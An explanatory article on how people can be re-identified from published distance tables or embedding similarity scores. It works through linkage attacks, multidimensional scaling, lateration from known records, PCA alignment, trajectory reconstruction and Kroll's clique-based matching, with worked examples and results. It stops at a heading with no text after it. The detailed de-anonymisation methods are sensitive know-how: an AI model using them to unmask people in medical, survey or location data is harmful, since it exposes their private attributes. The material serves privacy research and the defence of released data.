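# Can people be re-identified from published distances or embedding similarity scores?

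## What does it mean to publish distances instead of records?

Statistical agencies, hospitals and survey institutes keep files with one record per person. A record is everything the file holds about that person, such as age, sex and home address in a survey, or photographs and notes in a hospital. Researchers want to use these files, and the holders have to protect the people in them. Statistical disclosure control, the branch of statistics that deals with this conflict, usually removes names, replaces exact details with coarser ones, or adds random errors. A holder can also withhold some or all of the contents and publish the distances between records instead. Companies do something similar when a trained model compares photographs, texts or patient histories and returns a score for how alike they are. In both cases, the question is whether someone could use the numbers to work out who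 the people are.

Kroll (2014), in *A graph theoretic linkage attack on microdata in a metric space*, gives a four-person example. Alice, Bob, Eve and Walter come from London, Paris, Madrid and Berlin. A holder who wanted to hide names and birthplaces could publish each person's sex and year of birth, together with the distances between the birthplaces in kilometres:

| | Woman, 1978 | Man, 1965 | Woman, 1943 | Man, 1931 |
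|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 1978 | 0 | 343.6 | 1264.0 | 930.9 |
| Man, 1965 | 343.6 | 0 | 1052.9 | 877.5 |
| Woman, 1943 | 1264.0 | 1052.9 | 0 | 1869.1 |
| Man, 1931 | 930.9 | 877.5 | 1869.1 | 0 |

These are the pairwise distances of the file, one for every two records. No city appears among them.

### Why distances are enough for many analyses

Many statistical methods use only the distances between records, not their positions. Clustering groups records that lie close together, and a nearest-neighbour search finds the record closest to a given one. *Anonymisation of geographical distance matrices via Lipschitz embedding* (Kroll and Schnell, 2016) gives further examples from epidemiology and social research: a test for spatial clusters of infectious disease, filling in a missing answer from the most similar respondent, and Moran's I, which measures whether places near each other tend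 to have similar values.

The usual alternative is to replace each address with a district or a shortened postcode. Kroll and Schnell object that this destroys precision for pairs of people who live near each other, who matter most when a disease spreads locally. They also point out that anyone with the coordinates, even blurred ones, can calculate approximate distances, so publishing only the distances reveals less than publishing the blurred map.

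Distances also help in record linkage, which means finding records about the same person in different databases. Two hospitals without a common patient number may have to compare encoded names and addresses. Schnell, Klingwort and Farrow (2021), in *Locational privacy-preserving distance computations with intersecting sets of randomly labeled grid points*, argue that the distance between two addresses would make linkage more precise, because people who move mostly stay in the same region. They also mention two American medical surveys with additional files that give the distance to the nearest eligible hospital.

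### Embeddings, distances and cosine scores

The distance between two homes can be measured in kilometres, but photographs and clinical notes have no obvious unit of distance. Developers therefore use an encoder, a trained model that turns each record into a list of numbers called an embedding. The encoder is trained to give similar records embeddings that lie close together. OpenAI sells two current text encoders, whose embeddings contain 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default.

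Two measures of closeness are common. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between embeddings *a* and *b*, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. Cosine similarity compares the embeddings' directions. It is the dot product *a*·*b* (the sum of the products of corresponding numbers) divided by the product of the embeddings' lengths. It equals 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

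Many systems scale every embedding to length 1, and then the two measures are interchangeable. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a·b = 1 + 1 − 2 cos(a, b) = 2 − 2 cos(a, b).

If two vectors have length 1, their squared distance is 2 − 2 × their cosine, so anyone who has the cosine can calculate the distance, and vice versa. For example, *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6 and a squared distance of 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8, which is 2 − 2 × 0.6. For such vectors, a similarity matrix, the table of cosines between all pairs of records, therefore contains the same information as a table of pairwise distances. OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* states that the company's embeddings have length 1 and that ranking by cosine or by distance gives the same order.

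If embeddings are not unit length, converting a cosine to a distance also requires knowing their lengths. The identity applies only to the cosine itself, and some services instead return a score on their own scale.

### Four kinds of release

How much a recipient can do depends heavily on how many of these numbers are released. The table below assumes a collection of 1,000 records and, for systems that return only the closest records (the top-k neighbours), k = 10.

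| Release | What comes out |
|---|---|
| Full table of pairwise distances | 499,500 distances, published once |
| Scores for every stored record | 1,000 scores per query |
| Ranked neighbours with scores | 10 records in order and 10 scores per query |
| Neighbours without scores | 10 records per query |

The standard example of a full distance table is a survey file with distances between respondents' homes. In the scheme Kroll and Schnell discuss, the data holder publishes the survey answers without locations and adds the distance table, and everyone knows which row of the table belongs to which respondent. For embeddings, the counterpart is the similarity matrix. *ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) lists removing duplicates, clustering and auditing a model for bias as reasons to release such a matrix.

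Face matching provides an example of scores for every stored record. Rekognition, a service from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, turns face images into vectors and compares them. It returns a similarity between 0 and 100 but never the vectors. According to AWS's *SearchFacesByImage* documentation, the service drops matches below 80 unless the caller chooses another threshold. The caller can set the threshold to 0 and request up to 4,096 faces, which should return a score for nearly every face in a collection smaller than that. AWS does not explain on its service card how this score relates to a cosine, so the formula above does not apply to it directly.

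Hospitals have begun to build searches for similar patients, which return a ranked list with scores. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from 1,522 cases at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. An encoder embeds each child's history, and the search ranks other children by cosine similarity. In a pilot with 25 intensive-care cases, clinicians saw three similar patients for each new admission. The similarity scores were close together, averaging 0.724 for the best match and 0.720 across the ten best.

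Many retrieval systems use the scores only to pick records, then give the records themselves to the user or a language model. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* describes a system of this kind that stores more than 2,000 decisions by a hospital's cancer specialists as embeddings under anonymous case numbers. Each case has several embeddings, among them one for the clinical history and one for the diagnosis, so a patient can be a neighbour in more than one way. *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction* describes a system that finds the 50 most similar patients and passes physicians' notes on the closest ones to a language model. Systems like these can discard the scores before anyone sees them, so the only distance information left is which cases were nearest.

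Each row of the table contains less information than the one above it, but only for a single query. A published distance table is fixed and covers only the people in the file, whereas someone with access to a search service can choose the queries and keep sending them. If each query returns every score, a thousand queries against a thousand records yield a million scores.

### Why removing names does not stop re-identification

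Holders who publish records without names often assume that the result is anonymous. The best-known counterexample is in Sweeney (2002), *k-Anonymity*. A Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees had data on about 135,000 employees and their families, with nearly a hundred attributes for each medical visit. It removed the names, gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for twenty dollars. Both files contained postcode, date of birth and sex. Six people on the voter list shared the birth date of the state's governor, William Weld. Three of the six were men, and Weld was the only one of those three in his postcode area. His medical records were in the insurance data, so Sweeney could identify them as his.

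This is the ordinary linkage attack. The file without names is the target file, and the attacker's list of named people is the identification file. Their shared attributes are quasi-identifiers, which don't name anyone but together can narrow the candidates to one. Sweeney's earlier work on the 1990 census suggested that the combination of postcode, sex and date of birth was likely to be unique for 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87%.

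Weld was easier to re-identify than most people. *SoK*, Powar and Beresford's 2023 review of 94 attacks on data privacy, recounts the researcher Daniel Barth-Jones's criticism of the case. Not every resident is on the voter list, so a single match there may be the wrong person, and an attacker usually cannot be sure that the target is in the medical file either. Weld's hospital stay after a public collapse placed him in the medical file, and photographs of him voting placed him on the voter list. In general, an attacker ends up with a probability. I think the 87% figure likewise measures how many people are exposed to this kind of match, and that fewer could be confidently named.

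Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity, which requires every combination of quasi-identifier values in a file to occur at least k times. Any match with outside data then leads to a group of at least k records. The idea still guides decisions about data releases. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) cites the Ontario privacy commissioner's limit of 0.09 on re-identification risk, which corresponds to a group of about eleven if the attacker can only guess which record in the group is the right one.

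The method assumes, as Sweeney states, that the data holder can tell which attributes an outsider might also have. Film ratings showed how hard that is. Powar and Beresford recount that in 2007 Narayanan and Shmatikov matched users in a Netflix data set without names to public ratings on the film site IMDb. Distances pose the same difficulty, because two respondents of the same age and sex can differ in how far they live from everyone else, and an outsider with an address book can calculate those distances. Kroll's attack uses them to pair the people in two files so that the distances agree.

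Linkage has also become easier. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) notes that older attacks took expertise and a lot of manual work, and that language models reduce the need for both. *AgentDoxx* (2026) mentions an automated pipeline that re-identified 9 of 33 scientists in a set of interviews.

### Three different harms

Sweeney illustrates k-anonymity with a table of eleven patients in which k is 2. Two rows describe Black women born in 1965 in the same postcode area, and both list hypertension. Suppose a man knows that a colleague who fits this description is in the file. He cannot tell which row is hers, so he has not re-identified her, but he has still learned that she has hypertension. This is attribute disclosure, and k-anonymity does not prevent it.

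Now suppose that the holder also publishes the distances between the patients' homes, and that the man has recognised the row of another patient, who lives next door to his colleague. If only one of the two rows is for a home a few metres from that neighbour's, that row is his colleague's. He has then re-identified her, meaning that he has attached her identity to a record without a name, and he now knows that everything else in the row is about her.

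Alternatively, he may not know whether she was a patient at all. Finding that out is called membership inference. It can be harmful even if he can't tell which row is hers, for example when the file covers only the patients of an addiction clinic. It also makes the other two harms possible, since his conclusion about hypertension depended on her being in the file. A face-matching service can indicate membership directly, because a very high score for a named person's photograph suggests that the person is already in the collection.

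### What an attacker may hold

Kroll's attacker needs an identification file with names and a way to calculate, at least roughly, the distances between the people in it. This is easy with homes, because the attacker can look up the coordinates of the addresses and measure the distances between them. Kroll and Schnell add that for small files such an attacker may not even need age or sex. With embeddings, the attacker needs photographs or texts of the named people and an encoder whose distances are comparable to the published ones.

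Having the same encoder as the holder would meet that last requirement, and access to it is sometimes for sale. Any OpenAI customer can embed text with the company's models, and the smaller one costs one dollar for about 62,500 pages. An encoder that a hospital has trained further on its own patients' data, as Great Ormond Street's team did, is much harder to get.

An attacker may also have known records, which are published records whose owner or content the attacker already knows. The neighbour's row in the example above was a known record. Respondents can usually recognise their own record, and a relative or doctor may recognise several.

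The right to send queries matters only for services, and it varies between them. AWS requires permission to search a collection, which keeps out strangers but not an employee or a client with an account. Razeghi and Rahimi assume a far stronger attacker, who has unlimited computing power and may know every record except one. They do so because differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's record changes the output only slightly, has to hold against anyone. Most real attackers know much less, and one who has names but can't calculate comparable distances can only use the ordinary linkage attack.

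## How much of the original data can be rebuilt from distances?

An attacker who has only a table of exact distances can rebuild the arrangement of the records, but not its position or orientation. If the homes of 1,000 survey respondents were dots on a sheet of clear plastic, the distances would determine where the dots sit relative to one another, but not where the sheet belongs on a map of the country, how far to turn it, or which side faces up. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues, 2015) explains that the same holds for records with any number of attributes. Shifting, rotating or reflecting all the points together leaves every distance unchanged, and two arrangements with the same distances differ only in these ways.

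The table's 499,500 distances are also far more than the arrangement needs, since 1,000 homes have only 2,000 coordinates between them. This surplus often lets an attacker work around errors and fill in missing entries. For example, Dokmanić and colleagues took the travel times in minutes between Lausanne, Geneva, Zürich, Neuchâtel and Bern from a Swiss railway timetable, treated them as distances, and calculated positions for the five cities. After rotation and scaling, the result was very close to the real map, even though trains make different numbers of stops and go around lakes and mountains.

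### From the table back to the points

The method behind the Swiss map is classical multidimensional scaling, which psychologists developed in the 1950s. Its first step, double centring, turns distances into dot products. Measure every record *x* from the centre of the collection, and let *s* be the average squared length of the records. The squared distance between records *i* and *j* is

D_ij = ‖x_i‖² + ‖x_j‖² − 2 x_i·x_j.

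The average of row *i* is ‖x_i‖² + s, because the dot products in a row add up to zero. The average of column *j* is ‖x_j‖² + s, and the average of the whole table is 2s. Therefore

−½ (D_ij − row average − column average + overall average) = x_i·x_j.

The second step finds the eigenvectors of the new table *G*, which are lists of numbers *u* such that *Gu* = λ*u* for some number λ, called the eigenvalue. Scaling an eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying it by √λ gives one coordinate for every record. If the records have *d* attributes, at most *d* eigenvalues are nonzero, so anyone with the table can also estimate how many attributes the records have.

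Turgay, Pedersen and colleagues (2008), in *Disclosure Risks of Distance Preserving Data Transformations*, use an example with a single attribute. Five people are 25, 95, 4, 60 and 32 years old, and the holder publishes only the differences between their ages:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70 | 21 | 35 | 7 |
| B | 70 | 0 | 91 | 35 | 63 |
| C | 21 | 91 | 0 | 56 | 28 |
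| D | 35 | 35 | 56 | 0 | 28 |
| E | 7 | 63 | 28 | 28 | 0 |

Take the entry for A and B. Its square is 4,900. The squared distances in A's row average 1,323, those in B's row 3,675, and those in the whole table 1,983.52. Double centring gives −½ (4,900 − 1,323 − 3,675 + 1,983.52) = −942.76. After the same calculation for every entry, one eigenvalue differs from zero, and its eigenvector gives these coordinates:

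| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered | −18.2 | 51.8 | −39.2 | 16.8 | −11.2 |
| Equally good mirror image | 18.2 | −51.8 | 39.2 | −16.8 | 11.2 |

The average age is 43.2, and the first row contains the exact differences from it. An attacker who has only the table doesn't know the average and can't tell which row is right.

### Known records remove the remaining freedom

This gap once looked like enough protection. In *Privacy-Preserving Clustering by Object Similarity-Based Representation and Dimensionality Reduction Transformation* (2004), Oliveira and Zaïane proposed that a data holder could share only a table of dissimilarities between records and let someone else cluster them. According to Turgay and colleagues, Oliveira and Zaïane proved that the table alone does not violate privacy if the attacker knows nothing about the domain. That condition is the proof's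 weak point. Turgay and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system's security must not depend on keeping anything secret except a key that can be changed. The layout of a hospital database is not very secret, and national statistics on age, sex and income are public. *Revisiting “Privacy Preserving Clustering by Data Transformation”* (2010) nevertheless still listed pairwise similarity as one of three categories of method.

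Known records are the most direct way to remove the freedom. Suppose that a file has *d* attributes and that the attacker knows the contents of *d* + 1 records, p₀ to p_d, and which rows of the table belong to them. Let *x* be any other record and δ_i its distance from p_i. Each distance gives an equation:

δ_i² = ‖x‖² − 2 x·p_i + ‖p_i‖².

The term ‖x‖² makes the equation quadratic, but it is the same in all of them. Subtracting the equation for p₀ removes it:

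δ_i² − δ₀² = 2 x·(p₀ − p_i) + ‖p_i‖² − ‖p₀‖², for i = 1, …, d.

This leaves *d* linear equations for the *d* unknown attributes of *x*. They have exactly one solution unless the known records are badly placed, such as three homes on one straight road. This procedure is called lateration, and surveyors use it with *d* = 2.

Suppose the attacker knows that A is 25 and B is 95. The equation becomes δ₁² − δ₀² = 8,400 − 140x. C is 21 years from A and 91 from B, so the left side is 8,281 − 441 = 7,840, and x is 4. For D the left side is 0, so x is 60. For E it is 3,920, so x is 32.

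Exact distances allow the original values to be recovered exactly, however large the file. If a survey publishes distances between homes, three respondents who recognise their own rows and pool their addresses can locate everyone else. Records with many attributes are better protected because recovering them requires more known records. An embedding of 1,536 numbers would take more than 1,500, which an attacker could gather easily only where an API compares texts of the attacker's choosing.

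### When the attacker knows only the population

Turgay and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no known record. In the table of ages, the largest distance is 91, between B and C, so one of them is the youngest and the other the oldest. If B is the youngest and is given the age of 0, then D, E, A and C are 35, 63, 70 and 91. If more than half of the population is under 40, this looks wrong, because only two of these five people are. If C is the youngest instead, then A, E, D and B are 21, 28, 56 and 91, and three of the five are under 40. The attacker then adds one year at a time to all the ages and keeps the version that best matches the population's age distribution. Here the correct shift is four years. Five people are too few for a meaningful comparison, but several thousand are enough.

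With several attributes, the attacker also has to find the right rotation. Turgay and colleagues use principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a cloud of points is most spread out, then the most spread-out direction at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the cloud's covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues measure the spread along them. Rotating a cloud rotates its directions but leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. The attack has five steps:

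1. Build any arrangement of points that agrees with the distance table.
2. Calculate the covariance matrix of this arrangement and that of the population.
3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of both.
4. Pair the eigenvectors by the size of their eigenvalues and rotate the arrangement so that the pairs line up.
5. Each eigenvector could still point either way, so take them one at a time, try both directions and keep the one that fits the population better.

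The idea of using principal components came from *An Attacker’s View of Distance Preserving Maps for Privacy Preserving Data Mining* (Liu, Giannella and Kargupta, 2006). In that paper, the data holder publishes the records after a secret rotation, and the attacker has a sample from the same population. Multidimensional scaling produces such a rotated copy from a distance table, so an attack on one kind of release also works on the other. Liu and colleagues tested all 2^d possible reflections for d attributes. On artificial data this took about two and a half minutes with two attributes and 35 hours with twelve. Checking one direction at a time, as Turgay and colleagues do, is much faster but somewhat less accurate.

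Turgay and colleagues tried the attack on the Adult Census file, a public data set of 48,842 people, using age, years of education, sex and weekly working hours. They estimated the population's distribution from 5,000 people and attacked the distances among 2,000 to 40,000 others. On average, the recovered records were off by about 3% of the largest possible distance, and in some runs by only 2%. They reported a precision of three years for age. They also attacked a file of 398 cars with five attributes, including weight, horsepower and fuel consumption. The error was 6.5% for 50 cars and fell to about 2% as the number of cars grew. However, some cars in the larger tests were also among the 200 used to estimate the distribution, which makes the error look smaller.

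The census test avoids that overlap, but it still favours the attacker, because the attacker's 5,000 people come from the same file as the targets. A real attacker might have only a national survey from another year or with different definitions. The attacker also needs to know how the attributes vary together. An attacker who has only separate statistics for age, education and working hours has no covariance matrix to align with, and Turgay and colleagues leave that case to future work.

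The attack fails on some data even when the attacker knows the population perfectly. If the attributes are uncorrelated and equally spread, the data form a round cloud that looks the same after every rotation, so the attacker has no direction to line up. Uncorrelated attributes with different spreads can still help the attacker, unless the data holder rescales them all to the same spread. In tests on artificial data, Turgay and colleagues found that the error rose dramatically as the eigenvalues became similar. Liu and colleagues explain that when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small error in estimating them can put the directions in the wrong order. If the cloud is symmetrical, the attacker also can't tell it from its mirror image.

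As a defence, Liu and colleagues suggested multiplying the records by a random matrix that preserves distances only approximately. They showed that the directions of greatest spread disappear when the result is averaged over all such matrices. But a data holder would use a single matrix for the whole file, and if that matrix preserves the distances almost exactly, it also preserves the shape of the data. Turgay and colleagues list this defence among those their attack defeats, because the attack needs only the distances, but all the tests they report use exact distances.

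For locations, an attacker can use cities as landmarks instead of principal components. In *A Practical Location Privacy Attack in Proximity Services* (2013), Mascetti, Bertolaja and Bettini considered a friend-finder app whose server learns only the distances between users who are friends. They simulated 16,000 users in France. Their attack groups users who are close together and looks for the eight largest groups. It then assigns these to cities among the eleven largest in France, so that the distances between groups match those between cities. Finally, it uses lateration, with areas in place of exact points, to narrow down everyone's position. With no known records and most of the distance table missing, the attack correctly placed more than 60% of the users within an area smaller than 50 square kilometres. This result is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers drew the users'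 positions from the same population density map that the attacker used.

### Fewer known records than attributes

Attackers will often know a few records, but fewer than *d* + 1. *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs* (Giannella, Liu and Kargupta, 2009) works out what such an attacker can do with a rotated and shuffled copy of the data. The attacker knows the contents of a few original records, but not which rows of the copy they became.

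The attacker first compares distances to find the rows of the records they already know. In the table of ages, suppose the attacker knows the file includes a 25-year-old and a 95-year-old. Their ages differ by 70, and only A and B are 70 apart. If A were 95 and B 25, C would have to be 116, so A is almost certainly 25 and B 95. If the attacker also knows the file includes a four-year-old, the match is certain, because only C is 21 from one of the two and 91 from the other. With exact distances and many attributes, coincidental matches are rare. Giannella and colleagues matched nearly all the known records to the right rows in their experiments.

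Next, the attacker estimates the other records. Suppose that *k* of the known records are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. They span a flat space of *k* dimensions, such as a plane when *k* is 2. For any other record, the attacker can calculate the closest point in this space and the distance *r* to it, but not the direction from that point to the record within the remaining *d* − *k* dimensions. The record could therefore be anywhere on a sphere of radius *r* around that point. When only one dimension remains, there are only two possible positions, which are mirror images of each other.

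In Giannella and colleagues' attack, the attacker picks a candidate at random from a sphere. The chance of a good guess is the share of the sphere's surface that lies close enough to the true record. Two points on a sphere of radius *r* are never more than 2*r* apart, so if *r* is small enough, every guess is good. The attacker can calculate *r* from the published data, so they know in advance which records are easy to estimate. If the holder has hidden the shift as well as the rotation, the attacker measures positions relative to one of the known records, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

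A test of the attack used 18,668 records with 16 attributes. Four known records were enough to estimate another record to within 15% with certainty, and to within 7% with a probability above 0.8. The attack took less than 30 seconds on a laptop. On artificial data with 100 attributes, the probability of success stayed near zero until the attacker knew about 60 records, then rose sharply to one. In real data, attributes tend to depend on each other, so a few known records can come close to many of the rest. The artificial attributes were much closer to independent.

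These probabilities apply to the record that is easiest to estimate, which the attacker finds by searching the whole file. They don't mean that four known records would expose an arbitrary person's data, and the risk to a particular person may be much lower than they suggest. One exposed record is still a failure for a data holder who has promised to protect everyone. The 16 attributes describe letters of the alphabet, so the test shows how the method performs on real data but not how exposed people would be.

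### Journeys rebuilt from distances

Trips have far more numbers per record. Kaplan, Pedersen and colleagues (2009), in *Discovering Private Trajectories Using Background Information*, treat a trip as a list of positions at regular intervals, so a trip with 500 positions is a point with 1,000 coordinates. The distance between two trips is the straight-line distance between their points. The attacker knows some of the trips in a file, perhaps from having made them, and knows the distance from each of them to an unknown trip. Exact lateration of a 500-position trip would require 1,001 known trips.

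Kaplan and colleagues started with a random trip instead of solving the equations. A computer then adjusted it in small steps to bring its distances to the known trips closer to the published ones. In tests on real GPS data, they report that 60 known trips were enough to rebuild a trip with 500 positions for private cars in Milan. For school buses in Athens, whose trips had 1,096 positions each, 50 known trips gave an average success score of 0.8. Exact lateration would have taken 2,193 known trips.

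The success score is e^(−20g), where *g* is the average distance between the rebuilt and true positions, divided by the length of the trip. A score of 0.8 means the rebuilt positions are off by an average of 1.1% of the trip's length, or about 110 metres on a ten-kilometre drive. Kaplan and colleagues judged that a reconstruction scoring 0.6 reveals the general area in which someone was moving, and one scoring 0.85 reveals some but not all of the streets.

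The sphere of candidates helps explain why so few trips were enough. A vehicle's consecutive positions are close together, and buses keep to similar routes, so an unknown trip lies close to the flat space spanned by the known ones. The sphere's radius is then small, and any trip with the right distances is close to the true one. However, the attacker knew a large share of the data, 60 of 135 trips (44%) in Milan and 50 of 145 (about a third) in Athens. Kaplan and colleagues also treated the Milan trips as if they had all started together and had the same timing, which was not the case, so they rebuilt the routes with altered speeds.

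Knowing typical speeds raised the score by up to 0.05 in Milan when the attacker had 20 to 40 known trips, but made little difference in Athens. Random errors in the distances harmed the method less than they would harm exact lateration, and it still worked as long as the errors were not too large. Giannella and colleagues later found their own method much more accurate than Kaplan's, but their attacker chose the easiest record, while the attacker using Kaplan's method had to take one at random.

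### Values are not yet names

All of these attacks recover attribute values. After a successful attack on the Adult Census distances, the attacker knows that some row describes a woman of about 42 with a certain education and working week, but not who she is. To identify her, the attacker still needs an ordinary linkage attack. Age to within three years is much weaker evidence for that than a date of birth, and many women would fit the description. But if the rebuilt values include a diagnosis, anyone who already knows whose row it is learns the diagnosis without a linkage attack.

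Once locations have been rebuilt, identifying the people can take little more work. Kaplan and colleagues describe a trip that stays at one place overnight, at a second from eight to ten in the morning, and at a third for the rest of the day. The driver probably lives at the first and works at the third. With an address register, the yellow pages and perhaps a short drive past the three places, someone could identify the driver and find out that the second place is a hospital. A rebuilt map of survey respondents' homes similarly comes close to a list of addresses, although several people may live at each one. An attacker who already has the addresses of named people can also use Kroll's attack, which compares the distances directly without rebuilding the locations.

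## How are names attached to records by comparing two sets of distances?

Kroll's attack compares two tables of distances. The data holder published one with the target file, and the attacker calculates the other from an identification file. If some people are in both files, the distances between them should appear in both tables, and the attacker can use these matching distances to work out which row belongs to whom.

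Kroll described the attack in a working paper in 2014 and in a longer journal article in 2015. The attack assumes that the attacker has a list of named people and can calculate the distances between them at least roughly. The attacker doesn't need to know whether any particular person is in the target file. The distances can be of any kind, including travel times.

### Turning two files into one graph

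Kroll treats each file as a graph, a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between them. Each record is a vertex, labeled with the quasi-identifiers that both files contain, such as age and sex. An edge connects each pair of records, and its weight is the distance between them.

An ordinary linkage attack compares only labels such as age and sex, so it cannot choose between ten rows that match Anna's. The distances may help. Suppose the attacker guesses that row 8 is Anna and row 20 is Ben. If the two rows are 312 kilometres apart and so are Anna's and Ben's homes, both guesses are more likely to be right. If the homes are 40 kilometres apart, at least one guess is wrong.

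To compare all guesses in this way, the attacker builds a product graph. Each of its vertices is a candidate match (v, w), which pairs a row v with a named person w who has the same label. An edge joins two candidate matches (v₁, w₁) and (v₂, w₂) if

v₁ ≠ v₂, w₁ ≠ w₂ and d(v₁, v₂) ≈ d′(w₁, w₂).

Here d is the published distance, d′ is the attacker's distance, and ≈ means the two are equal within some tolerance. The conditions v₁ ≠ v₂ and w₁ ≠ w₂ prevent a row from getting two names or a person from getting two rows. An edge therefore means both matches could be correct at the same time.

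A clique is a set of vertices that are all connected to each other. In the product graph, k candidate matches form a clique exactly when they pair k different rows with k different people, each row has the same labels as its person, and all k(k − 1)/2 distances agree. Finding a consistent set of matches is therefore the same as finding a clique. Researchers in pattern recognition have used this equivalence since the 1970s, and Kroll applied it to files of personal records.

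The attacker looks for the largest clique because a small one can easily be a coincidence. Two wrong matches form a clique if just one distance agrees by chance, while ten wrong matches need 45 distances to agree. The attacker accepts the matches in the largest clique and drops the rest. This clique isn't guaranteed to be correct, but the larger it is, the less likely it is to be a coincidence.

### An example with ten writers

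Kroll illustrates the attack with a file of ten European writers. The holder removes their names and birthplaces, replaces the year of birth with the century, keeps the language, and publishes the distances between the birthplaces. The attacker has a list of ten named writers with their birthplaces. Four people are in both files, but the attacker doesn't know that. Language and century alone give these candidates:

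| Rows in the target file | Language and century of birth | Named writers who fit | Candidate matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian, 14th | Boccaccio | 1 |
| 2 | Spanish, 16th | Cervantes, Lope de Vega | 2 |
| 3 and 6 | German, 18th | Goethe, Heine | 4 |
| 4 and 7 | French, 17th | Molière, Corneille | 4 |

The other four rows fit nobody on the attacker's list. An ordinary linkage attack would end here, with eleven candidate matches and only row 1 identified.

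The attacker now calculates the distances between the named writers' birthplaces and joins two candidate matches if the distances differ by less than five kilometres. Some tolerance is necessary because the holder and the attacker may look up coordinates in different places. Kroll imitated this by taking one set from Wikipedia and the other from a geocoding program. Nine pairs of candidate matches pass the test, and six of them connect the same four matches:

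| Rows | Published distance (km) | Named writers | Attacker's distance (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1,261 | Boccaccio and Cervantes | 1,260 |
| 1 and 3 | 729 | Boccaccio and Goethe | 731 |
| 1 and 4 | 886 | Boccaccio and Molière | 887 |
| 2 and 3 | 1,424 | Cervantes and Goethe | 1,423 |
| 2 and 4 | 1,034 | Cervantes and Molière | 1,033 |
| 3 and 4 | 479 | Goethe and Molière | 479 |

These four matches form the only clique of that size. All four are correct, and they include everyone who appears in both files.

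The other three agreements are coincidences. Rows 6 and 7, for instance, belong to Schiller and Racine, who were born 449 kilometres apart. Heine and Corneille were born 450 kilometres apart, so the guesses that row 6 is Heine and row 7 is Corneille agree with each other, although both are wrong. Neither guess agrees with any other candidate match, so their clique has only two members.

The result also depends on the tolerance. Lope de Vega was born in Madrid, 30 kilometres from Cervantes's birthplace. If the attacker allowed differences of up to 30 kilometres, Lope de Vega could take Cervantes's place and all six distances would still agree. The attacker would then have two cliques of four and no way to choose between them.

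### The simulation

For a larger test, Kroll drew addresses at random from the German telephone book and gave each one a sex and one of eleven age bands, in the proportions of the 2011 census. The target file and the identification file had 500 records each, and 50 people were in both. Matching on age and sex left 15,517 candidate matches, about 31 for every row. Only 50 were correct, so an attacker picking one at random would be right about once in 310 attempts.

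Before calculating the published distances, Kroll moved each home in the target file by adding Gaussian noise to its coordinates. The standard deviation σ ranged from 0.005 to 0.05 degrees, or about 550 metres to 5.6 kilometres from north to south. Following Kerckhoffs' principle, Kroll assumed that the attacker knows σ. This is realistic because, as Cremer, Jehmlich and Lenz (2025) note in *Extension of Spatial k-Anonymity*, data holders quite often describe their masking method in the published metadata, partly so that researchers can interpret their results.

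An attacker who knows σ can work out how far apart two distances can be and still count as equal. In the simulation, the attacker takes 1,000 random pairs of points in Germany, adds the same kind of noise and records how much each distance changes. Two distances then count as equal if their difference falls within the middle fraction α of these changes, where α is a chosen threshold. At α = 0.9, the attacker accepts differences from −1.1 to 1.2 kilometres when σ is 0.005, and differences of up to 11.5 kilometres either way when σ is 0.05. An edge therefore joins two correct matches with a probability of about α, whatever the noise level.

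Kroll ran the attack 100 times for each setting and measured two things. Precision is the share of the attacker's matches that are correct. Recall is the share of the 50 common people whom the attacker matches correctly. The averages for some of the settings were:

| Noise σ | Threshold α | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
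| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

With little noise and a threshold of 0.9, the attack named about 36 of the 50 people and made almost no mistakes. It missed the others because every pair of matches in a clique must agree. Fifty correct matches have 1,225 distances between them, and about one in ten fails the test at this threshold, so the correct matches almost never form one clique. A lower threshold makes this worse. At 0.1, the largest clique of correct matches has only three or four members, and with strong noise an accidental clique can easily be as large.

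More noise lowers precision but hardly changes recall, because the attacker's tolerance grows with the noise. In a typical run with σ = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.9, the attack produced 30 correct matches and 22 wrong ones. The wrongly named people probably live in roughly the same area as the real respondents, because to join a clique with 30 correct matches, a person must live at a plausible distance from all 30. An attacker with the wrong name for a row would then still learn roughly where the respondent lives.

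Kroll repeated the test with 2,000 records in each file and 200 people in common. At a threshold of 0.9, precision was 1.00 and recall was 0.65 with the least noise, and they were 0.81 and 0.62 with the most. Precision was probably higher than in the earlier test because the records were labeled with exact ages instead of age bands. Age bands would have produced about 250,000 candidate matches, far too many for Kroll's program.

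Kroll also used the larger files to test k-anonymity, suppressing combinations of age and sex that occurred fewer than k times, for k up to 10. The attack ignored the affected rows. With k = 10, an attacker who has only age and sex should get at most one match in ten right. When the attacker also had the distances, precision stayed close to 1 at low noise and recall fell only slightly. Adding a distance table to a k-anonymous file can therefore undo much of its protection.

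### How much noise would be enough?

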